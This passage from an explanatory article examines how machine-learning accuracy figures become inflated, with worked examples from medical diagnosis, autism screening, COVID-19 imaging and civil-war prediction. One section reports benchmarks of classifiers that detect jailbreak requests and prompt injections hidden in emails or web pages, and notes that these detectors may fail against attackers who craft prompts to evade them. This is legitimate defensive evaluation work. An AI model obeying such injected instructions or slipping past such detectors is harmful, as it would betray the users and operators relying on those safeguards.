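Chance error alone doesn't make published scores too high on average. But Kapoor and Narayanan warn that publication bias, documented in several fields, can also affect research that uses machine learning. Suppose many teams each test a model with a true AUC of 0.75 on their own 11 outbreaks, and journals accept only results of 0.80 or more. The standard error is about 0.085, so about 28% of the teams pass. Their published AUCs average about 0.85, which is 0.10 too high, even though each team ran an honest test. This is the same effect as reporting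 the best of many models, except that nobody knows how many teams tried.

There is no evidence that this happened with the civil-war model, whose true AUC could be above or below 0.85. But the calculation shows why a high score from a small test deserves less trust than the same score from a large one. If each team had 110 outbreaks instead of 11, only about 3% of the teams would reach 0.80, and those teams' published AUCs would average 0.81.

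## How do the choice of test cases and of metric flatter a classifier?

A test set can be easier than the cases the classifier will handle in use, even when none of the test cases appeared in training and the developer checks the score only once.

Suppose a hospital tests a classifier on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers. The classifier recognises 95% of severe cases but only 60% of mild ones. It correctly clears 98% of healthy volunteers, but only 80% of people who have similar symptoms from another cause. The test therefore gives a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. If 70% of the ill patients who come to the clinic have mild disease, the sensitivity in use is

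0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.705,

or about 71%. If everyone else who comes has similar symptoms, the specificity is 80%.

### Clear cases and healthy controls

In a case-control design, researchers recruit people known to have a disease and, separately, people known not to have it. The alternative is to test everyone who arrives with certain symptoms and diagnose them afterwards, which includes mild and confusing cases in their natural proportions. Case-control studies are easier to run, especially when the disease is rare.

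Medical researchers have tried to measure how much this design raises accuracy. They use the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity/(1 − sensitivity) × specificity/(1 − specificity).

A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. To measure the effect of a study design, researchers divide the odds ratio in studies that use it by the odds ratio in studies of the same test that don't. A result above 1 means the design makes the test look better.

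*Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) compared 218 evaluations of medical tests. Studies with a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). For the test with 80% sensitivity and specificity, a threefold increase in the odds ratio would raise both to about 87%.

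Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the exercise on 487 other studies and separated two kinds of case-control design. In studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the odds ratio was 4.9 times as high, enough to turn 80% accuracy into 90%. In other case-control designs, it was only 1.1 times as high. This fits their explanation that severe cases are easier to detect and healthy people cause fewer false alarms. But the 4.9 comes from just five studies of two tests, and its interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, which includes no effect. The overestimate was large for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

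The choice of patients can also make a test look worse. Studies that selected patients by referral for the test had odds ratios half as high as studies that selected them by symptoms. Rutjes and colleagues speculate that patients who are very likely or very unlikely to have the disease don't get the test, which leaves the difficult cases.

Evidence from AI models is mixed on whether the choice of test cases inflates accuracy. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (2026) pooled studies of models that detect heart attacks from ECGs. Sensitivity was 92.3% in retrospective studies, which use existing records, and 66.2% in prospective ones, which enrol patients as they arrive. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) found only a slight difference: sensitivity was 89% in selected groups of patients and 85% in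 unselected ones, with almost the same specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* (2026), on a disease of the hip bone, even found higher accuracy in the four studies that used controls with other diseases than in the eight that used healthy controls.

All these comparisons are between studies that also differ in their models, images and patients, and those differences can hide a real effect or create a false one. Changing the test cases within a single study isolates the effect better.

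### Leaving out the borderline cases

Kapoor and Narayanan use a 2012 autism study by Wall and colleagues as an example of biased sampling. Wall and colleagues tried to shorten a standard assessment in which a trained examiner observes a child for 30 to 45 minutes and scores 29 aspects of behaviour. The assessment sorts children into three groups: autism, a milder "autism spectrum" group, and neither. They left out the middle group because it had too few children. Their classifier used only eight of the 29 scores and was 100% accurate in cross-validation.

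Other researchers later repeated the analysis on a more balanced dataset of 1,033 children. They reported the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses:

| Children included | All 29 scores | The eight chosen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Autism and neither | 99% | 94% |
| Autism, autism spectrum and neither | 90% | 83% |

In the second row, the classifier had to separate children in either autism group from the rest. Adding just 73 borderline children lowered the average by 9 to 11 points. The task was still easier than real diagnosis because the classifier only had to reproduce a result that the assessment calculates from the same scores.

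Test sets can lose their difficult cases in less obvious ways, for example when researchers keep only the cases on which experts agree. *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology* describes a model whose AUC was 5% to 11% higher, depending on the diagnosis, on a separate collection of images than on test images from the study that supplied its training data. The separate collection had a larger share of images that human readers had classified the same way, and the model also did better on such images within the original study. Part of the difference may come from wrong labels, since at least one reader must be wrong when two disagree. Either way, a test on outside data can be easier than a test on a developer's own data.

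### Positives and negatives from different sources

A test set with many difficult cases can still be easy if its positives and negatives come from different places. A classifier can then use a source shortcut, which is any sign of a case's origin that predicts the label in the dataset but not in practice. The earlier section on related records described this for a specialist centre and a general clinic.

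The shortcut works even if both places supply both kinds of case. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 chest X-rays, and 30% of those from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 2% from hospital B. A classifier that gives every image from A a higher score than every image from B, and learns nothing about lungs, has an AUC of 0.76:

- A positive comes from A and a negative from B in 0.9375 × 0.583 = 54.7% of pairs, and the classifier ranks all of these correctly.
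- Both images come from the same hospital in 42.7% of pairs, which are ties and count as half.
- In the remaining 2.6%, the positive comes from B and the negative from A, and the classifier ranks them the wrong way round.

Within either hospital, the AUC of this classifier is 0.5.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US institutions to test how well such models generalise. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, models trained on images from one hospital did not generalise to another because hospitals produce images in subtly different ways.

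Many more classifiers with inflated accuracy appeared during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers needed images of a new disease quickly, and often combined recent collections of COVID-19 images with older collections of images from other patients. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that the resulting models used confounding factors instead of signs of disease, so they appeared accurate but failed in new hospitals. They called this way of collecting data a nearly ideal scenario for learning shortcuts. A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts, such as the patient's position and text printed on the image, as a major reason.

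Later work suggests that the problem lay in particular collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trained models to respond only to one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, and tested whether that property alone could separate COVID-19 images from the rest. It could in COVIDx, a widely available collection that computer scientists had put together, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other shortcuts, because the method finds only the kinds that researchers think to look for.

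Adding more data from the same sources doesn't remove a shortcut, since the new images carry it too. Testing on outside data doesn't always expose the shortcut either. If another team also took its COVID-19 images from one place and its comparison images from a different one, the same shortcut may predict the label in both datasets. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues warn that a good score on external data is not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease.

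### Holding out a whole source

When a dataset combines many sources, a developer can measure how well a model does on a new one:

1. The developer records which source each case came from.
2. The developer sets aside every case from one source and trains the model on the others.
3. The model classifies the cases from the source set aside.
4. The developer repeats this for each source and reports the individual scores as well as the average.

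Setting aside a whole source for testing works only if the remaining sources include both classes. If every positive comes from hospital A and every negative from hospital B, setting aside A leaves no positives to train on.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the test to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content and instructions that an attacker hides in an email or web page for an AI system to read. The benchmark combined 105,000 prompts from 17 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset was often enough to know the label. A simple classifier could identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

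Fomin trained classifiers on the internal activity of four language models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The gap between the two ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models. Results for individual datasets also varied widely around the averages. On one set of hidden instructions, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the classifier for the smallest model caught none.

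It is less clear that shortcuts caused the gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. The gap was also large (12.5 points of accuracy) on five datasets that contained both harmless and malicious prompts. Some of the gap may come from kinds of attack that were missing from the training data. Fomin also pooled scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which may have widened the gap because pooling can lower the AUC, as the previous section explained. Pooling can't explain the whole gap, since accuracy on single datasets fell by up to 25 points.

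*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that a classifier that detects hidden instructions had an accuracy of 100.0% with a random train-test split, but 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to three types missing from the training data. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, so near duplicates probably contributed to the perfect score.

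Detectors of machine-written text have the same weakness. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa, a standard language model, to tell human from machine writing. When trained and tested on one collection of academic peer reviews, the detector had an AUC of 1.000. On MAGE, a collection that covers ten kinds of writing, the same detector's AUC was 0.533, barely better than guessing. But a new source isn't always harder. A detector trained on MAGE had an AUC of 0.982 on MAGE and 0.988 on an early collection of ChatGPT answers that wasn't in its training data.

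A test on familiar sources may also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), tree-based detectors were the most accurate on the collection they had trained on, but linear detectors performed more consistently on other collections.

The result of testing a classifier on held-out sources depends on which sources the developer has. Fomin notes that the test is too optimistic if the datasets resemble one another because their makers used similar methods, and that it can err in either direction if the datasets don't resemble real traffic. The test also measures little of how the classifier would perform against attackers who study it and write prompts to get past it.

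### Class balance

Developers often build a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, even when positives are rare in use. This changes the positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence, the share of cases that are positive, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The table applies this to 10,000 people and a classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90:

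| Prevalence | Correct alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 0.90 | 90% | 50% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 0.50 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 0.083 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.009 | 90% | 99.9% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but the share of its positive predictions that are correct falls from nine in ten on a balanced test set to one in 12 at 1% prevalence, and its F1 score falls from 0.90 to 0.15. In a case-control study, the researchers decide how many cases and controls to recruit, so a positive predictive value calculated directly from the study mostly reflects that decision.

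Readers can correct for this by putting the real prevalence into the formula. At 1% prevalence, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 needs a specificity of about 0.991 just for half its alarms to be correct. The correction assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same in use as in the study, but they won't be if the study left out mild cases and confusing controls.

As the first section showed, plain accuracy rewards ignoring the rare class. At 1% prevalence, it favours the classifier that never raises an alarm by nine points. Most of Wall and colleagues' data came from 612 children with autism and 11 without, so answering "autism" every time would have been about 98% accurate, which makes their 100% much less impressive. Averaging sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem because any classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

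The AUC doesn't depend on class balance either, but it can hide failures at the thresholds people would use, because it also covers thresholds with far more false alarms than anyone would accept. When Shen and colleagues held out each of MAGE's ten kinds of writing in turn, the average AUC was still high, at 0.934, but at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts, the detector caught 59% of machine texts, compared with 80% when it had trained on all ten kinds.

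Even the 59% is optimistic, because a user could find the right threshold only by collecting human texts of the new kind. The detector gave 60.4% of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written, so any threshold up to 0.95, fixed in advance, would have flagged most of them. The AUC can stay high despite this because it measures only whether machine texts tend to score higher than human ones. Which threshold is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as discussed in the section on high-stakes uses.

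### When the figure is right and the claim is wrong

A model can do worse in a new place even if its original score was accurate. As the first section noted, a pneumonia detector's accuracy at one hospital can be correct for that hospital and wrong only as a claim about hospitals in general. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly distinguish a test set that doesn't match the scientific claim from a model that fails when people apply it to a different population.

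When a model scores worse on a new population than it did in its original test, a developer can look for the reason by testing it on new cases drawn at random from the original population. If the score there is about as high as before, the model has failed to transfer. If it drops there too, the original figure was inflated, or the original population has changed since the first test. A developer can correct an overly broad claim simply by narrowing it, but making the model work elsewhere may take new data or a new model.

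An accuracy claim may not be useful even when it is limited to the kinds of cases tested. Fomin's AUC of 0.996 may be a fair estimate for new prompts from the same 17 datasets, but a company that wants to block attacks has little interest in those prompts. A test on severe cases and healthy volunteers is even harder to defend, because no clinic has to tell only those two groups apart.

An accurate estimate can also go out of date. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) warns that performance can change after deployment when a clinic buys different imaging equipment, the software is updated, or the disease becomes more or less common.

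## How large is the inflation, and how common?

The size of the inflation depends on the mistake, the model and the data. In experiments on ordinary tabular data, common mistakes raise the AUC by between zero and about five points on average. In some published work, however, correcting the mistakes removed almost all of a model's apparent predictive performance. Reviewers have found leakage in anything from a small minority of papers to nearly all, depending on the field and how they checked.

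### Common mistakes on ordinary tables

Roth and Sharma used the paired design described in the first section, comparing a faulty run with a clean run on the same data. Roth's 2,047 datasets have a median of about 1,900 cases and 18 features. Sharma used six public datasets and two synthetic ones. The table gives the average change in AUC, in percentage points.

| Mistake | Roth | Sharma |
|---|---|---|
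| Scaling features on all the data | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| Filling in missing values with medians from all the data | Not reported | −0.11 |
| Stopping training at the best test score | +0.8 | Not tested |
| Choosing features with all the labels | +0.1 with fewer features than cases, +1.8 with more than one feature per ten cases | +1.93 |
| Target encoding on all the data | +2.1 | +2.42 |
| Copying test cases into the training data | +1.3 to +2.6 for flexible models, with 10% duplicates | +1.52, with 20% of test cases copied |
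| Splitting dated records at random | +2.3 | Not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten configurations | +4.0 | Not tested |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +4.5 in one experiment, 0 to +1.6 in another | Not tested |

Mistakes that use only the features usually do little harm. When Roth scaled, encoded and compressed the features on the full data in one run, the AUC fell by 0.7 points.

The two studies agree closely on target encoding, partly by luck. Sharma added a meaningless category with about five cases per value, and the inflation depends heavily on the number of cases per value. For logistic regression, it was 5.87 points with two cases, 1.24 with ten and 0.61 with fifty. The feature selection figure depends on a similar choice, because Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset before selecting up to 25 features.

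The inflation also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs, half of the total increase across all eight datasets. It added almost nothing on a wine dataset where the clean AUC was already 0.997. Four of the eight datasets had a clean AUC above 0.98, which left little room for inflation.

The inflation also depends on the type of model. Roth compared how duplicates affected six models, dividing the average change in AUC by its standard deviation across datasets. With 10% duplicates, this ratio was 0.37 for naive Bayes (a simple probability model), 0.44 for logistic regression, 0.78 for boosted trees, 0.90 for random forests, 1.01 for nearest neighbours and 1.11 for a single decision tree. The order matches how easily each model memorises individual cases. An unrestricted decision tree keeps splitting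 the data until it fits every training case, while logistic regression has only one weight per feature.

Sharma found the same for duplicates, which added 2.55 points for random forests and 0.65 for logistic regression. But faulty feature selection added more for logistic regression (about 2.5 points) than for random forests (0.74), perhaps because a forest can ignore many useless features. So a reader can't correct a published score by subtracting a fixed amount for each mistake.

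### How much of the gain from choosing by test score is real?

Picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised the AUC in 92% of Roth's datasets, by 4.0 points on average. The configurations came from a pool of 19 random forests, logistic regressions and decision trees, and the clean run used one of the 19, chosen at random. Only part of this gain is inflation, because a developer who compared the configurations properly on a validation set would also have beaten a random pick.

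With only one configuration to choose from, the two runs should score the same on average, but the faulty run scored 2.1 points lower and came out ahead in only 20% of datasets. Roth attributes this to noise in a single test, but noise should favour each run about equally often. If the faulty run had the same 2.1-point disadvantage with ten configurations, choosing among them added about six points rather than four.

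Roth used random seeds to separate luck from real improvement. Models that differ only in their seed should be about equally good, so any gain from picking the best seed is luck. By this measure, luck accounts for about 90% of the gain from choosing configurations in datasets of around 2,000 cases and about 10% in datasets of 10,000.

These shares depend on the size of the seed effect, which differed between Roth's two experiments. In one, choosing the best of ten seeds added 4.5 points. In the other, it added 1.6 points for random forests and nothing for logistic regression, which gives the same model whatever the seed. If luck added 1.6 points, it would account for 40% of the 4.0-point gain rather than 90%.

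The smaller figure seems a more plausible measure of the model's own randomness. In a separate check, a random forest's AUC varied across seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.27 points in the median dataset. The best of ten such scores would be about 0.4 points above average. The experiment with the 4.5-point figure may have varied something besides the model's seed, such as the train-test split.

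Roth also repeated four of the mistakes on subsamples of different sizes:

| Cases | Scaling on all the data | Choosing a configuration by test score | Choosing the best seed | Oversampling before the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +0.5 | +11.5 | +13.7 | +24.7 |
| 200 | +0.2 | +6.8 | +8.4 | +17.7 |
| 1,000 | +0.1 | +4.8 | +5.6 | +7.9 |
| 2,000 | +0.1 | +5.3 | +5.9 | +6.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.0 | +3.9 | +0.5 | Not reported |

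The gain from choosing a configuration levels off at nearly four points and is still 3.5 points with 100,000 cases. Luck should be negligible in datasets that large, so most of the remaining gain is probably a real difference between good and bad configurations. The seed effect falls from 5.9 points at 2,000 cases to 0.7 at 5,000, a steeper drop than chance error alone would predict. The figures above 2,000 cases come from a smaller group of 152 datasets, which may explain part of the drop.

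### Dates and combined mistakes

Roth compared a random split of dated records with a test in which each model trained only on earlier records. Training this way leaves less data for the first tests, so Roth used training sets of the same size for both methods. The random split raised the AUC by an average of 2.3 points across 14 datasets with genuine dates. It lowered the AUC by 0.6 points on 92 datasets of exchange rates, where past prices do little to predict future ones.

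The 2.3 points come from only a few datasets, and the effect was positive in only eight of the 14. The largest effect was 12 points, for credit card fraud, where fraud methods change over time. That was in a sample of 20,000 transactions, and the effect was only 1.3 points in the full set of 284,000.

When Roth combined four mistakes (scaling, feature selection, duplicates and tuning on the test set), the inflation in the median dataset was just 3% of the sum of their separate effects. Roth's explanation is that the strongest mistake sets a ceiling and the others add little. But the largest of four numbers is at least a quarter of their sum, so a ceiling can't explain a figure of 3%. Either the mistakes partly cancelled out or the combined run differed in some other way, so the result is weak evidence that mistakes don't accumulate in practice.

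### Weak signals and small samples

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) ran similar comparisons on brain scans from four large datasets. They used the strength of connections between brain regions to predict age, scores on a visual reasoning test, and attention problems. They measured performance by the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The table gives their results for a dataset of about 400 to 600 young people.

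| What the model predicted | Clean correlation | Choosing features on all the data | Repeating 20% of participants | Removing background variables from all the data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| Reasoning score | 0.30 | +0.17 | +0.14 | −0.09 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | +0.47 | +0.28 | −0.06 |

The first two mistakes inflated the result more when the scans had less real predictive power. The model for attention problems had no predictive skill, but faulty feature selection gave it a correlation of 0.48, which would look like moderate success. Faulty feature selection had the smallest effect in the largest dataset, which included nearly 8,000 children.

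The last column also shows leakage, but here it made the models look worse. The researchers removed the effects of background variables from the whole dataset before splitting it, instead of fitting that correction on the training data alone. In the ADHD speech study mentioned earlier, a correction for background variables raised the AUC, so such a correction can bias a result in either direction.

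Putting members of the same family in both the training and test sets raised the correlation by at most 0.02 in the full datasets, where most participants had no relative in the study, and by 0.02 to 0.04 in a subset of only twins. The effect was erratic in small samples. For reasoning scores, the change in a single run ranged from −0.34 to +0.25 in subsamples of 100 people, compared with −0.12 to +0.13 in subsamples of 400. A researcher with 100 participants therefore can't tell from one run whether the family overlap mattered.

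### Why the worst published cases are much larger

In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited an autism-detection system with a reported accuracy of 99.9%, measured as the average of sensitivity and specificity. After they corrected five faults, accuracy fell to 63.2%.

Removing two questionnaire datasets caused most of the drop, 36.2 points. In both, the label was whether a person's answers to ten questions added up to a set total, and the model had those answers as features. Another 8.0 points disappeared when the researchers replaced probabilities that part of the original system had generated from the labels with the model's real outputs, and stopped using the test site to choose the model. Refitting the scanner correction without the test site removed 1.3 points. These losses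 total 45.5 points, but the overall drop was 36.7 because the researchers also refitted the step that combines several models' predictions and switched to reporting their best corrected system, which together added 8.9 points.

Neither Roth nor Sharma tested features that define the label, and Sharma warns that leakage in real projects can be far larger than in the benchmark. Public datasets also tend to lack the structure that causes the worst inflation. Owners usually remove ID columns before publishing, so Roth could test related records on only one dataset, where the inflation was one point. Many medical studies have far fewer cases than the median of 1,900, and the subsamples showed that the same mistake can cause several times as much inflation with 50 cases.

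Real studies also often have more overlap than Sharma's experiment, which copied 20% of the test cases into the training data. In a study that splits EEG recordings into segments, almost every test segment may come from the same recording as some of the training segments. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, measured the effect of this overlap using DEAP, a public EEG dataset for recognising emotions. A classifier that predicted whether an emotion was pleasant was right 53% of the time on whole recordings. When they cut each recording into six segments and randomly divided the segments between the training and test sets, its accuracy was over 90%, and with 60 segments it was nearly 100%. When they kept each recording's segments in the same set, accuracy stayed at about 52%.

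They found the same pattern after attaching EEG sensors to a watermelon and labelling its recordings at random. Choosing features using all the watermelon data also raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

*Chasing Shadows* (2025) varied how much of the test set was included in the training data for a language model that looks for security flaws in program code. Adding 20% of the test set raised the F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. The score rose almost linearly with the amount added, as the overlap formula in the second section predicts.

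Researchers tend to audit results that look too good to be true, so the worst published cases aren't typical. Comparing all the studies in a field avoids some of this selection bias. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, 2026) found an average accuracy of 95.5% in studies with high leakage and 80.2% in those without. Some of the 15-point gap may come from other differences between the studies.

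In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) re-examined a review of models that predict whether treatment for depression will work. They found signs of leakage in 45% of the studies that used brain scans and 38% of those that used clinical data. Excluding these studies lowered the average diagnostic odds ratio from 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical data. For a test with equal sensitivity and specificity, this means accuracy falls from 78% to 73% for scans and from 69% to 66% for clinical data. Scans kept a small advantage, but the evidence for it was much weaker (p = 0.04).

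### How many published papers have leakage?

In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan combined 22 reviews from 17 fields and counted 294 papers with leakage. They keep a running list on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. By the May 2024 version, the list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields, drawn from 41 reviews. Roth still cited that total in May 2026.

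These totals can't be used to calculate error rates because they leave out the number of sound papers. Kapoor and Narayanan call their count a lower bound. They could not search systematically because fields use different words for the same errors, and a field that nobody has reviewed adds nothing to the total. Most reviewers also read only the papers, without checking the code. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the total of about 650 is probably "a vast underestimate". They suspect that medicine dominates the list because medical researchers check each other's work more.

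The totals also depend on how the two researchers count. A preprint of the survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), listed 329 papers from only 20 reviews, more than the 294 in the final version. The preprint included all 62 papers in a review of radiology, while the 2024 list includes 16. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 648 papers, nearly a quarter. So some papers on the list may not belong there, although many papers with leakage must be missing from it.

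Twenty reviews on the Princeton University list also give the number of papers they checked. Together they found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, a rough rate of 55%. The share ranges from 15% in a review of 122 neuroimaging papers to 100% in two reviews of fewer than 20 papers each. The overall rate can't be applied to machine learning research as a whole, because people are more likely to review a field when they already suspect a problem.

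Error rates vary just as widely in newer reviews. Khan and colleagues checked 101 papers that used DEAP and found at least one of four errors in 88. In 58 papers, the researchers appeared to have segmented the recordings before splitting the data. Of the 37 papers that reduced the number of features, only two clearly did so using the training data alone. Some of these judgements are uncertain because the papers described their methods vaguely. *Chasing Shadows* reports leakage in 57% of the papers it covers on language models in security research. The earlier reviews of billing codes and EEG diagnosis found likely faults in 40% and 62% of papers.

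By contrast, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. The reviewers relied on the studies' own descriptions of how they divided their data, and they acknowledge that unclear descriptions of preprocessing could hide subtler leaks. Practice may also have improved, but this kind of review can't show whether researchers are using better methods or only describing them better.

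A high rate of mistakes also doesn't mean that all the results are badly inflated. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* found that in more than 60% of 40 studies, researchers had selected features or filled in missing values before splitting the data. Faulty feature selection can make a model look accurate even when the data contain no signal, while filling in missing values with medians hardly affected the scores in Sharma's experiments, so we can tell little from the combined figure about how many of the scores are wrong.

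### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan measured how much leakage changes a field's conclusions by reanalysing research on civil war prediction. Models in this field use facts about a country, such as its income and whether it is a democracy, to predict whether war will break out. Political scientists had long used logistic regression. Several newer papers claimed that more complex models, such as random forests, were far better, and some reported near-perfect performance.

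Of the 124 papers found in a systematic search, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in four of the 12, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

| Paper | Error |
|---|---|
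| Muchlinski et al. (2016) | Filled in missing values in the training and test data together |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | Wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in |
| Wang (2019) | Wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in |
| Kaufman et al. (2019) | Used features that stood in for the outcome |

When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the models, the complex models in three of the papers were no longer better than logistic regression. In Wang's paper, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The errors affected logistic regression too, but the complex models overfitted more easily to the false patterns.

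Three of the four errors involved filling in missing values, a step that had almost no effect in Sharma's experiments. Sharma removed 20% of the values at random and replaced them with medians, which contain no information about the labels. More complex methods estimate each missing value from the other columns. If those columns include the outcome, the filled-in values contain information about the test labels, and the inflation grows with the number of missing values. Errors in this step can therefore determine a particular study's result, even if they have little effect on average.

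Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common leakage is in political science. But every claim that complex models were superior depended on an error, which is a reason to be wary of surprising results. None of the errors in the four papers was visible from the text, so reviewers would have needed the code to find them. Logistic regression also performed comparably, even though political scientists had designed the logistic regression models to explain past wars and had not tuned them to predict new ones.

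## Why does inflated accuracy do most harm in high-stakes use?

The harm from an inflated accuracy figure depends on the decisions people base on it. A streaming service that overestimates how well it predicts viewers' tastes loses a little money, and it can see within weeks that people aren't watching what it suggests. When a hospital, a court or a child-protection agency relies on an inflated figure, each mistake does far more harm, and the people in charge may never discover it.

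### A screening programme in numbers

Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people for a disease that 2% of them have, so 200 are ill and 9,800 are healthy. The developer claims that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95, but in this population they are actually 0.80 and 0.85.

| | As claimed | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 190 | 160 |
| Ill people missed | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 490 | 1,470 |
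| All alarms | 680 | 1,630 |
| Positive predictive value | 28% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |

Accuracy is only ten points lower than claimed, but the programme misses four times as many ill people and falsely alarms three times as many healthy ones. The number of errors depends on how far each measure is below 100%, so losing a few points from a high claimed figure can multiply the errors.

Inflated accuracy can also reverse the decision on whether to screen at all. Suppose a false alarm, which may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, does one fifth as much harm as finding an ill person does good. If finding one ill person counts as one unit of benefit, the claimed figures give a net benefit of 190 − 490/5 = 92. The true figures give 160 − 1,470/5 = −134, so the programme does more harm than good. The two sets of figures lead to opposite decisions if the benefit of finding one ill person is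 between 2.6 and 9.2 times the harm of a false alarm, and to the same decision otherwise.

### How a small inflation gets a model approved

Buyers and regulators often have to accept or reject a model based on its score. Suppose a hospital group buys only models with an AUC of at least 0.80, and a developer offers one with a true AUC of 0.78. If the test has a standard error of 0.02, the model has a 16% chance of passing when the test is unbiased. If the test inflates the AUC by 0.03, which is well within the range that common mistakes produce, the chance rises to 69%.

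A larger test set makes this worse. With 16 times as many cases, the standard error falls to 0.005. The model then has almost no chance of passing an unbiased test, but a 98% chance of passing the inflated one.

The threshold also affects which models end up in use. Suppose 1,000 models have true AUCs normally distributed around 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.04. About 106 of them reach the threshold of 0.80. If every score is inflated by 0.03, about 309 pass (ignoring chance error), and about two-thirds of those have a true AUC below 0.80.

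### Why the mistakes are common and last so long

Serious outcomes are usually rare, so developers have few positive cases. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within five points either way requires about 246 ill people, which at 2% prevalence means testing about 12,300 people. Developers who can't test that many tend to reuse a small dataset, oversample the rare class or recruit severe cases separately, and each can inflate the score when done carelessly.

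Institutions that make serious decisions, such as hospitals, courts and welfare agencies, also tend to keep many records per person, which makes random splits misleading.

Once a model is in use, people act on its predictions, which changes the outcomes needed to check it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. If treatment prevents half of those deteriorations, only 40 of the patients deteriorate, and the model's positive predictive value appears to be 40% rather than 80%. An alarm can also make a model look more accurate than it is, by leading someone to look for and record a problem that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. So neither good nor poor results after deployment prove whether the original accuracy estimate was inflated.

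Some errors are never recorded. If the health service in the example follows up only the people with alarms, it sees the 160 correct alarms and the 1,470 false ones, but not the 40 missed cases. It could still notice 1,630 alarms instead of the 680 expected from the claimed figures, although a higher rate of disease could also explain part of such an excess.

Inflated accuracy is hard for buyers to detect before they sign a contract. A hospital that sees 50 cases of a disease a year would need about five years to collect 246 cases, and it may lack the staff or model access to run a proper test. Epic's sepsis model had been available for about three years before the University of Michigan's critical evaluation appeared.

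Researchers don't reliably correct such errors quickly either. The suicidal-ideation study was retracted more than five years after publication. Kapoor and Narayanan point to evidence that papers that fail to replicate tend to be cited more often than those that replicate, which can lead to further optimism about prediction.

### Screening calls about child abuse

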